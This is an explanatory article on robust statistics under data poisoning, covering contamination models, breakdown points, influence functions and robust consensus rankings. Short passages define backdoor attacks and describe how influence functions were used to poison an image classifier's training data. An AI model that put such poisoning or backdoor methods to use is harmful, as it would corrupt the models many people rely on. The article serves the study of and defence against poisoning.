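# Robust statistics against data poisoning, and its extension from real-valued data to rankings

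## Poisoned data and ranking data: the basic concepts

Robust statistics studies how far an estimate can move when part of the data is wrong. It took shape in the 1960s in the work of John Tukey and Peter Huber. Wrong values can enter a dataset by accident, through a faulty instrument or a misplaced decimal point, or because someone puts them there to change the estimate, which is called data poisoning. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) lists data poisoning and natural outliers in biological datasets among the problems that have made robust estimation pressing again.

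Most of the theory of robust statistics concerns numbers and vectors. Rankings, such as ballots, search results, or a human annotator's ordering of several chatbot answers, are a different kind of data. They cannot be added together or halved, and much of classical robust statistics relies on such arithmetic.

### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration, insertion or removal of training data to change what someone estimates or learns from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they happen during training, when an algorithm fits a model to data, or during deployment, when the finished model makes predictions on new inputs. A poisoner controls some of the training samples. In what the taxonomy calls evasion, the attacker acts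 only at deployment and cannot change the training data, so they alter an input instead, for instance by changing an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Evasion spoils the prediction on the altered input, while poisoning can spoil the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training samples that carry a pattern, then adds the same pattern to a test input to cause an error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

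*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) traces data poisoning from computer security to deep learning, online learning and large language models. The earliest poisoning attacks it describes targeted software that generated signatures for worms (2006) and spam filters (2008). It separates indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, from targeted ones. An average or an election result has no deployment stage in which an attacker could tamper with further inputs, so poisoning is the attack that matters for simple statistics.

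### Estimates as functionals

A functional T is a rule that turns a probability distribution into an estimate, so it can be defined without reference to a particular dataset. The mean and the median are both functionals; the median returns the point that splits the probability in half. Putting weight 1/n on each of n data points gives a probability distribution called the empirical distribution of the data. Applied to the empirical distribution of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean functional gives 4 and the median functional gives 3.

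The same rule applies to the unknown distribution F behind the data. In the setup of *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), the estimate converges to T(F) as the sample grows, provided the points are drawn independently from F. A functional depends only on the proportion of each value in the data, so shuffling the data or duplicating every point does not change the estimate.

If P is the clean distribution and Q is the one the poisoner produces, robustness to poisoning depends on how far T(Q) can lie from T(P) when Q is close to P. One summary of this robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest poisoned fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. There are several ways to define how close Q is to P.

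### Three adversaries

Write ε for the poisoned fraction, the share of the data the adversary controls. Huber's contamination model, from 1964, replaces P by the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εH,

where H is any distribution the adversary chooses. Each data point comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from H otherwise. Fake accounts that join an honest crowd are a fair picture of this: ten fakes among ninety honest users make ε = 0.1, and none of the honest users disappears. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an equivalent condition for discrete data, which is that the new distribution Q must satisfy Q(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) for every value x. The adversary can pile up probability anywhere but can shrink no value by more than the factor 1 − ε.

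A more permissive model uses total variation distance, the smallest share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into another. For discrete distributions it is half the sum of absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The adversary may now pick any Q within total variation distance ε of P. This includes every Huber mixture, because the mixture differs from P by ε(H − P), so its distance from P is ε · TV(P, H), which is at most ε. It also includes distributions that are not Huber mixtures. Suppose three values have probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and ε = 0.1. A Huber adversary can reduce the probability of the rarest value only to 0.045. An adversary who can pick any Q in the total variation ball can reduce it to zero by moving the 0.05 to the other values, which uses half of the allowed distance.

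Strong contamination drops the assumption that the adversary commits in advance. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, n samples are first drawn from the clean distribution. The adversary then inspects them and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. This model is much newer than the other two. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) dates the total variation version to 1965 and strong contamination to 2016. For elections, Liu and Moitra's *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) interprets the model as a coalition whose members see every honest ballot and then agree on what to submit.

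Strong contamination also defines a total variation ball, but the ball is centred on the original sample's empirical distribution instead of on P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that replacing εn of n points yields an empirical distribution within ε of the original one. In Huber's model the number of bad points is random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only its expected value is fixed. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, the expected number in Huber's model is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, while strong contamination allows at most 50.

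| Model | What the adversary may do | What the adversary sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | add probability | P, but no sample |
| Total variation ball | add and remove probability | P, but no sample |
| Strong contamination | replace up to εn points | the whole clean sample |

How much the choice of adversary matters depends on the task. Vallinayagam and colleagues study how many samples a test needs to decide which of two known distributions generated the data. Up to constant factors, the total variation adversary at level ε requires no more samples than Huber's adversary at level 2ε, and the factor 2 is the best possible. Letting the adversary see the sample first matters even less, since an adversary who doesn't see it can match that advantage with an arbitrarily small proportional increase in ε. At the same ε, however, the gaps can be wide. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean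 Testing* (2023) establishes sharp separations between adversaries who see the sample and those who do not, for tests about a mean in high dimensions. For discrete data, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that letting the adversary see the sample raises the number of samples needed at most polynomially. This bound covers rankings of a fixed list of items, which are discrete data.

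Guessing ε slightly too low can make a test fail. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which a test tuned to one level of contamination fails completely at a marginally higher level, however much data it receives.

Collecting more data does not eliminate the error from poisoning either. Diakonikolas and Kane show this for two normal distributions whose means differ by a suitable small multiple of ε. The adversary can choose a noise distribution for each so that the two mixtures are identical. An analyst with infinitely many samples would then know the mixture exactly but still could not tell which mean was the true one. Some error of order ε therefore remains even against Huber's adversary, the weakest of the three.

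### Rankings, comparisons and ties

A full ranking is an order of m items with no ties or omissions. It is a permutation σ, where σ(i) is the rank of item i and rank 1 is the best. The string ABC, for example, ranks A first and C last. Three items allow 6 rankings and ten items allow 3,628,800. If it does not matter who cast which ballot, a dataset of N rankings reduces to a count for each possible ranking, and dividing the counts by N gives a distribution. A consensus ranking is a single ranking chosen to summarise the data. The rule that chooses it is therefore a functional of this distribution, like the mean or the median, and *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one.

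A rule for combining rankings into one ranking cannot simply average the ranks. The ballot ABC gives A, B and C the ranks (1, 2, 3), and BAC gives them (2, 1, 3). Their average is (1.5, 1.5, 3), which is not a ranking.

Ranking data often consist of pairwise comparisons, such as "A beat B" and "C beat A", rather than full rankings. A common way to turn comparisons into an order is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a score and the scores determine the probability that one item beats another. Full rankings contain comparisons too, so a useful summary of either kind of data is the pairwise share, the fraction of voters who put i above j. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet knew in the eighteenth century. If three voters submit ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

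A bucket ranking allows ties. Goibert and colleagues define it as an ordered list of groups. For example, {A, B}, C ties A and B and places both above C. One can also read it as the set of full rankings that result from breaking the ties, in this case ABC and BAC. Three items have 13 possible bucket rankings, compared with 6 strict rankings.

### Distances between rankings

The Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. For rankings of m items, dividing this count by the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, gives a value from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed rankings. ABC and BAC differ only in the order of A and B, which is one of three pairs, so their normalized distance is 1/3.

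Spearman's distances compare ranks item by item. Spearman's rho, used as a distance, adds up the squared differences in rank, and Spearman's footrule adds up the absolute differences. Squaring gives more weight to a long move by a single item. For example, DABC and CBAD each reverse three pairs of ABCD, so they are equally far from it under Kendall tau. The squared differences from ABCD sum to 12 for DABC, where D moves three places, and to 8 for CBAD.

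### Kemeny, Borda and Copeland

Each of these distances gives a consensus rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest average distance to the data. With Kendall tau, this is the Kemeny ranking. The Kemeny ranking is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the central ranking in the Mallows model, a distribution whose probabilities fall geometrically with distance from that centre.

The Borda ranking orders the items by their average rank, best first. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) note in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* that it minimises the total Spearman rho distance, and that it is the only ranking to do so when no two averages are equal. They also describe the Copeland rule, which uses only the majority preference between each pair of items. An item gains one point for every rival it beats head to head and loses one for every rival that beats it, and the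 items are ordered by score.

The Copeland and Borda rules can disagree. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters, of whom 3 submit ABCD, 5 ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. C beats B by 11 votes to 10, and beats A and D by wider margins, so Copeland puts C first. Its full order is CBDA. But every voter places B above D, and Borda takes the size of margins into account. The average ranks are 1.90 for B, 2.19 for C, 2.86 for A and 3.05 for D, so the Borda ranking is BCAD. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about which candidate should win.

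Kemeny gives the same result as Copeland here, and a reformulation in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) shows why. The margin of i over j is the number of votes for i over j minus the number for j over i. Up to a constant, a ranking's Kemeny score is the sum of the majority's margins over all pairs where the ranking contradicts the majority, and the lowest score wins. In the example, CBDA agrees with every majority, so this sum is zero and CBDA wins.

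When majority preferences form a cycle, every ranking contradicts some of them. Finding a Kemeny ranking, which minimizes the total Kendall tau distance to the data, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm handles every case in time polynomial in the number of items. Bartholdi and colleagues proved this in 1989. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even with four voters, and Peters settled the case of three 25 years later, using a construction found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. With two voters the problem is easy, since either ballot is a Kemeny ranking. Borda needs only averaging and sorting, and Goibert and colleagues cite a guarantee that its total distance is at most five times the minimum.

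### A hundred voters and three items

For example, 100 voters rank A, B and C, and 51 of them submit ABC while 49 submit BAC. The resulting distribution puts 0.51 on ABC, 0.49 on BAC and 0 on the other four rankings. The share of voters who prefer A to B is 0.51, and the shares who prefer A to C and B to C are both 1. The average ranks are 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49 for A, 1.51 for B and 3 for C, so the Borda ranking is ABC.

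With three items one can find the Kemeny ranking by checking all six possibilities.

| Candidate ranking | Pairs reversed from ABC | Pairs reversed from BAC | Average Kendall tau distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 0.163 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | 0.170 |
| ACB | 1 | 2 | 0.497 |
| BCA | 2 | 1 | 0.503 |
| CAB | 2 | 3 | 0.830 |
| CBA | 3 | 2 | 0.837 |

Kemeny and Copeland also return ABC. The Copeland scores are 2, 0 and −2. The runner-up under Kemeny is BAC, whose average distance is only 0.007 larger.

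## The breakdown point: how much bad data an estimate survives

The breakdown point of the mean is practically zero for a large dataset, since one sufficiently extreme value can make the mean arbitrarily bad. The median has a breakdown point of one half, which is the highest possible for an estimator of the centre of a set of numbers if certain degenerate estimators are excluded. Statisticians have disagreed about which estimators to exclude and why.

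The term "breakdown point" comes from Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled that his inspiration was a 1967 paper by J. L. Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values", a more limited concept. The thesis also introduced the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to one point. This gives a straight-line approximation to the effect of contamination, and Hampel wanted to indicate how much contamination there could be before the approximation failed. The simplest measure he thought of was the distance to the nearest "pole", where the estimate goes to infinity as 1/x does at zero. His later rule of thumb was that the approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it.

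Hampel's published definition of the breakdown point, in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971), uses the Prokhorov distance between distributions. Under this distance, rounding every value slightly is a small change, and so is replacing a few values with anything at all. David Donoho and Peter Huber's 1983 paper became a standard reference for a simpler version for finite datasets. Hampel never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition, because he thought different problems called for different definitions.

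### Two definitions

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state both versions. Let d be a distance between distributions, scaled so that its largest value is 1, and let D be a distance between estimates that can grow without limit. The breakdown point of a functional T at a distribution P is

ε*(T, P) = inf{ε > 0 : sup D(T(P), T(Q)) = ∞},

where the supremum runs over all distributions Q with d(P, Q) < ε. To find it, one looks for the Q within ε of P that moves the estimate furthest, and raises ε until that movement has no limit.

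For a dataset x of n points, the finite-sample breakdown point is

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min{k : sup D(T(x), T(y)) = ∞},

where the supremum runs over all datasets y that differ from x in at most k points. These are the rules of strong contamination.

Some sources, including Loh and the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), report the largest fraction of bad data that an estimate survives instead of the smallest that ruins it. Their figures are lower by 1/n, which is negligible in a large dataset but noticeable in one with five points.

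### Mean, median and trimmed mean on five numbers

The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a median of 4. An adversary who replaces the 6 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202.8. To raise the mean to one million, they would replace the 6 with 4,999,986. An adversary who controls one point in five, or in general one point in n, can therefore move the mean to any value.

The median stays at 4 when 1,000 replaces the 6. The adversary does better by replacing the 2, which leaves 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000, with a median of 5. Replacing both the 2 and the 3 raises the median to 6. No two replacements can push it higher, because the middle value must lie within the range of the original data. With three replacements, the planted values are in the majority and the adversary can set the median to anything, so the breakdown point here is 3/5. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give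 the general formula for n values as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This approaches one half as n grows.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. An α-trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the points at each end and averages the rest. With α = 20% and the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it drops the 2 and the 6 and averages 3, 4 and 5. If an adversary plants one huge value, the trimming removes it, but if the adversary plants two, one of them enters the average.

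| Points replaced | Largest move of the mean | Largest move of the median | Largest move of the 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | unlimited | 2 | unlimited |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Hampel (1973) notes in *Robust Estimation* that the α-trimmed mean has a breakdown point of α in large samples. A 25% trimmed mean discards half the data, a quarter from each end, but it breaks once slightly more than a quarter of the points are bad, because the adversary can put them all at the same end.

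Hampel's survey also gives a real example. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published data on how much two drugs prolonged sleep, and later textbooks copied the ten differences between the drugs as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58, the 10% trimmed mean is 1.40 and the median is 1.30. Nobody planted the 4.6, and it is far too small to cause breakdown, but removing it lowers the mean by about a fifth, to 1.24.

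### Why one half is the ceiling

No translation-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. It is natural to require because, for example, moving the zero point of a temperature scale should not change which temperature an estimate refers to.

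The five numbers show why the ceiling exists. Suppose an adversary can replace three of them. They can keep the 2 and the 3 and add 100 to the others, which gives 2, 3, 104, 105 and 106. Or they can keep the 4, 5 and 6 and subtract 100 from the others, which gives −98, −97, 4, 5 and 6. The second dataset is the first one moved down by 100, so any translation-equivariant estimator gives two estimates exactly 100 apart. At least one of them must be 50 or more from the estimate on the original data. The adversary can use any number in place of 100, so the error has no limit and the estimator breaks down. The argument fails with only two replacements, because the first dataset needs three.

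Davies and Gather's proof uses the same argument for distributions. Let Q be half P and half a copy of P shifted by λ. Shifting Q back by λ gives a distribution that is half P and half a copy of P shifted the opposite way. Both distributions lie within distance ½ of P, yet their estimates differ by λ, which can be arbitrarily large. No estimator can tell from Q which half is real. Q is also a Huber mixture, so the adversary does not need to remove particular values or see a sample.

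Their theorem covers other groups of transformations as well. For any estimator that is equivariant under the group,

ε*(T, P) ≤ (1 − Δ(P))/2.

Δ(P) is the largest share of the probability that a transformation can leave in place, considering only transformations that push every estimate infinitely far when applied repeatedly. A translation moves every point, so Δ(P) = 0 and the bound is ½.

Measures of spread illustrate the effect of Δ. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their own median. Davies and Gather apply it to a sample of eleven values, in which 1.3 occurs five times and 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 occur once each. Stretching the data around 1.3 does not move the five equal values, so Δ is 5/11 and the finite-sample form of the bound is 3/11. The median absolute deviation falls short of this bound because replacing a single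 value can break it down. If 1.3 replaces the 1.0, six of the eleven values coincide and the measure falls to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread because analysts often divide by it. If all eleven values had been different, breakdown would have required replacing five of them. The breakdown point can therefore depend on the dataset as well as on the estimator.

Davies and Gather themselves considered the link between equivariance and breakdown fragile. Their proof needs the far half of the data to be an exact copy of the near half, as in

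1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ.

If the fourth value is 1.51 + λ instead, a translation-equivariant estimator can exploit the difference of 0.01 to avoid breaking at that sample. The median breaks at both samples, so equivariance alone does not explain its behaviour. Hampel replied that such an estimator probably has a breakdown point of 0.005 under the Prokhorov distance, which allows for small shifts in the values. His reply seems right for poisoning, since an adversary who chooses the values can make the copy exact.

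### Estimators that never break

If equivariance is not required, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to achieve. An estimator that always returns zero ignores the data, so no amount of contamination can break it. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Davies and Gather, 2005) discusses an estimator of male life expectancy that returns 75 for every dataset. Insurance companies could end up with such an estimator because German law specifies which life expectancies they must use.

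Marc Genton and André Lucas had proposed a definition that excludes these cases. Under it, an estimator has broken down once contamination leaves it able to take only finitely many values as the clean data vary, so a constant has a breakdown point of 0. Davies and Gather objected that, because computers store numbers to finite precision, every estimator used in practice would already have broken down. They also thought the definition ignored the size of the error. An insurer forced to assume a lifespan of 75 years would notice the effect but survive, whereas 65 would be ruinous because it is much further from how long people live.

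A less obvious example came from a referee, who suggested estimating the slope of a line through the origin when two thirds of the points lie at x = 0 and one third at x = 1. Davies and Gather took the ordinary least-squares slope and clipped it to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of points. The clipped slope can never be infinite, so its breakdown point is 1, even though only the points at x = 1 carry information about the slope, which seems to rule out a breakdown point above 1/3. The clipped slope also converges to the true slope as the data grow, because the limits widen.

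Clipping the slope gives very little protection. Suppose there are 300 points, the true slope is zero, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares slope is then the average of the 100 y-values at x = 1, with a standard error of 0.1. Changing one of those values to 31,000 moves the clipped slope to its limit of 300.

Davies and Gather concluded that comparing breakdown points is useful only among equivariant estimators. Hampel disagreed. Equivariance had played no part in his definition, and he had explicitly considered correlation coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1. Yves-Laurent Grize had worked out their breakdown points in an unpublished 1978 thesis. In one situation these were 0.29 for Kendall's rank correlation and 0.21 for Spearman's, while for some other distributions both were 1. Hampel was at first disappointed that the results were not simpler.

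In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather tested whether the word "breakdown" fits such cases. They took 20 points with a Spearman correlation of −0.332 and moved them one at a time towards a perfectly increasing pattern. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. The last value is a breakdown under Grize's definition, but the correlation had risen gradually, and each value fairly described the data at that stage. They then took 20 values from a standard normal distribution and moved them one at a time about 200 units to the right. The median stayed near zero for nine moves and jumped to about 100 at the tenth.

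This disagreement matters for rankings because a statistic confined to a bounded set cannot move infinitely far, so the usual definition gives it a breakdown point of 1 however poorly it performs. A consensus ranking of a fixed list of items is such a statistic. Davies and Gather later wrote an addendum on finite groups, which include groups of permutations.

### How far an estimate moves before it breaks

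The maximum-bias curve records the worst error at each level of contamination. In the notation of Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, it is

B(ε; T, F) = sup |T(G)|,

where G runs over all Huber mixtures (1 − ε)F + εH and F is centred so that T(F) = 0. The breakdown point is the value of ε at which the curve becomes infinite.

For the median of standard normal data the curve has a simple formula. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of the contamination far out on one side, say the right. The new median is then the point t with half the total probability to its left, all of it clean, so (1 − ε)Φ(t) = ½, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Solving for t gives

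B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(0.5/(1 − ε)).

Peter Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias in this setting than the median. Croux and Haesbroeck derive formulas for the maximum bias of the trimmed mean and of the midrange, which here means the point halfway between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table lists the maximum bias of all three estimators for normal data, in units of the standard deviation.

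| Poisoned fraction | Median | 25% trimmed mean | 25% midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.189 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 0.370 | 0.523 |
| 24% | 0.407 | 0.498 | 0.889 |
| 30% | 0.566 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 40% | 0.967 | unlimited | unlimited |

The trimmed mean and the midrange have the same breakdown point, 25%, but at 24% contamination the midrange can be wrong by nearly twice as much. The trimmed mean's worst error is still only about 0.55 standard deviations as contamination reaches 25%, but beyond that it has no limit. Even 10% contamination can shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations, which may matter a great deal when comparing two groups that differ by 0.1.

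Moderate values can do more damage than extreme ones. Croux and Haesbroeck study an estimator that finds the shortest interval containing a given share of the data, such as half, and returns its midpoint. Values planted far away have no effect, because the shortest interval leaves them out. Values planted closer in can pull the interval towards them and cause a considerable error.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical breakdown point very pessimistic by construction. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must change to move the estimate by at least η, a distance the analyst chooses. The classical breakdown point is the limit as η goes to infinity. For the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the threshold breakdown point is 1/5 when η is at most 1, 2/5 when η is above 1 but at most 2, and 3/5 when η is larger.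 For the mean, it is 1/5 for every η. They give exact formulas for a broad class of estimators and extend the idea to hypothesis tests, where they measure how many observations must change to reverse the test's decision. Breakdown functions for consensus rankings have the same form, with a distance between rankings in place of η.

### The price on clean data

The breakdown point also doesn't measure how precise an estimate is when the data are clean. On normal data the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 points is roughly as precise as the mean of 64. Croux and Haesbroeck put the efficiency of the 25% trimmed mean at 84%. Its breakdown point is half the median's, but they recommend it over the median and the other estimators they compare because it is more efficient and its maximum-bias curve is close to the median's for contamination up to a quarter.

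*Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1991) looks for the estimator with the smallest maximum bias at a required level of efficiency. When the scale is known, the best choice is very close to an estimator Huber proposed in 1964, which treats small deviations as the mean does and caps the influence of large ones. Raising the efficiency from 64% to between 90% and 95% adds relatively little to the maximum bias. Huber's estimator can have a breakdown point of one half, the same as the median's, so the breakdown point alone gives no reason to prefer it to the median.

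Some statisticians came to treat a high breakdown point as a goal in itself, especially in regression. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, attributed this partly to his own 1983 paper with Donoho. He thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was just as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%. There is some evidence on how much protection accidental errors require. Hampel's 1973 survey cites figures of about 10% wrong values in engineering data, 8–12% in a spot check of a clinic's records and 5–7% in seismogram readings, and concludes that 5–10% is the rule rather than the exception. The breakdown point of a 25% trimmed mean is comfortably above those rates. The rates can't be used to predict the fraction of data corrupted by deliberate poisoning, which depends on how much of the data the adversary can reach.

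## The influence function: what a single bad point does

Unlike the breakdown point, the influence function describes what happens when contamination has only just begun. It measures how fast the estimate moves, which depends on where the bad point lies. For a functional T, a distribution P and a point x, it is

IF(x; T, P) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t,

where δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. In other words, it is the derivative of T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) at t = 0: move a small share t of the probability to x, and divide the change in the estimate by t.

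The gross-error sensitivity, written γ*, is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. If a Huber adversary controls a small fraction ε of the data, the largest shift they can cause in the estimate is about εγ*. Loh uses this approximation to connect the influence function with the maximum bias.

### The mean and the median

Moving a share t of the probability to x changes the mean from μ to (1 − t)μ + tx = μ + t(x − μ). The influence function of the mean is therefore x − μ. Its size grows without limit as x moves away from μ, so γ* is infinite.

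For the median m, let F be the distribution function and f its density, and suppose x lies above m. The new median mₜ must satisfy (1 − t)F(mₜ) = ½, because all the added probability lies to its right. Differentiating at t = 0 gives −½ + f(m)m′ = 0, so the median moves at the rate 1/(2f(m)). A point below m moves it at the same rate in the other direction:

IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)).

A point a million units above the median has the same influence as a point just above it. The density is in the denominator because, where the data are sparse, the median must move further to pass a given share of the probability. For a standard normal distribution, f(m) is 0.399, so γ* is 1.25.

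The approximation εγ* is close to the median's exact maximum bias at low contamination, but underestimates it more as contamination grows. At 5% contamination, the approximation is 0.063 standard deviations and the exact value is 0.066. At 20% they are 0.25 and 0.32, and at 40% they are 0.50 and 0.97. At 50% the approximation is 0.63, but the exact maximum bias is unbounded.

The influence function also determines precision on clean data. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average squared influence divided by n. On standard normal data, the average squared influence is 1 for the mean and 1.253², or 1.57, for the median, so the median's efficiency is 1/1.57, or 64%.

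### M-estimators and Huber's loss

An M-estimator is the value T that minimises Σρ(xᵢ − T) for some loss function ρ. Squared error gives the mean and absolute error gives the median. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, the estimate solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0. With a share t of the probability moved to x, the condition becomes

(1 − t)E[ψ(X − Tₜ)] + tψ(x − Tₜ) = 0.

Differentiating at t = 0, where E[ψ(X − T)] = 0, gives

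IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(X − T)].

The influence function of an M-estimator thus has the same shape as ψ, and anyone who wants bounded influence can choose a bounded ψ.

Huber's loss is r²/2 for errors r of size at most k, and k|r| − k²/2 for larger ones. Its ψ equals r between −k and k, −k below that range, and k above it. For the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with k = 3, the Huber estimate is 4, the same as the mean. Replacing the 6 with either 1,000 or a million raises the estimate to 4.25.

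Huber justified this loss in 1964 with a minimax theorem. He considered normal data in which a fraction ε comes from an unknown distribution, symmetric about the same centre, and looked for the M-estimator with the smallest worst-case variance. The mean does badly because its variance includes ε times the variance of the contamination, which can be arbitrarily large. The best choice is Huber's loss. The worst distribution for it is normal in the middle with exponential tails beyond k, and Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for exactly that distribution. Neither side can then gain by changing its choice. The right k for a given ε solves

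2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε),

where φ is the normal density. For ε = 5% this gives k = 1.40. The worst-case variance is then 1.26 times that of the mean on clean data, compared with 1.74 times for the median.

The price on clean normal data is small:

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 100% |
| Huber, k = 1.95 (best for ε = 1%) | 2.05 | 99% |
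| Huber, k = 1.40 (best for ε = 5%) | 1.67 | 96% |
| Huber, k = 1.14 (best for ε = 10%) | 1.53 | 92% |
| Median | 1.25 | 64% |

Hampel derived Huber's estimator for normal data without assuming symmetric contamination, by minimising the variance on clean data subject to a cap on γ*. Each cap gives a different k. The median has the smallest γ* of any M-estimator of location in a broad class. Hampel's version suits poisoning better because a poisoner has no reason to plant points symmetrically. Points planted on one side shift the estimate, and Huber's variance theorem does not cover that shift.

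### Bounded influence without a high breakdown point

The influence function is a derivative at zero contamination, so an estimator can have a small γ* and still break down when a small fraction of the data is bad. The 5% trimmed mean has a γ* of 1.83 on normal data, not much worse than the 1.67 of Huber's estimator with k = 1.40. But the trimmed mean's breakdown point is only 5%, compared with 50% for Huber's estimator when the scale is known.

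An estimator can also have a high breakdown point and a very large γ*. If half of the data lie near 0 and half near 100, with very few in between, the density at the median is very low, so γ* is very large. The median still has a breakdown point of one half, but a handful of extra points can move it most of the way from one cluster to the other.

### Removing an example from a trained model

Training a model usually means finding the parameters θ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n)ΣL(zᵢ, θ) over the training examples zᵢ. The trained model is therefore an M-estimator with many parameters, and the same calculation applies to it. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, and add a small extra weight t to the loss of one example z. The new minimum θₜ satisfies

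∇R(θₜ) + t∇L(z, θₜ) = 0.

At θ̂ the gradient ∇R is zero. Expanding around θ̂ and keeping only first-order terms gives H(θₜ − θ̂) + t∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Each example has a weight of 1/n to begin with, so removing z means setting t = −1/n. The parameters then change by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient shows which way the example was pulling the parameters, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves as the parameters move. Multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that loss.

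Bounding ψ is not enough to bound this quantity. Loh points out that in linear regression, a point's influence is proportional to ψ(r)x, where r is the prediction error and x is the input vector. Huber's loss bounds ψ(r), but a poisoner who can choose the inputs can make x as large as they like.

The formula comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Computing H⁻¹ in full would take far too much computation for a large network, so they approximated only its product with the gradient they needed. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after removing each example and retraining. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, even though training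 had not converged.

They also used the formula to attack an image network with only its top layer retrained, on 1,800 images, to tell dogs from fish. Before the attack, the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Invisible changes to a single training image, chosen separately for each target test image, flipped 57% of those 591 classifications. Changes to ten training images flipped all but one. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) later poisoned training data in Huber's sense using exact derivatives, obtained by differentiating through the whole training process.

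### Accuracy in large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of H, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response function", which is roughly the effect of reweighting an example while keeping the model close to its current parameters and predictions. This can differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

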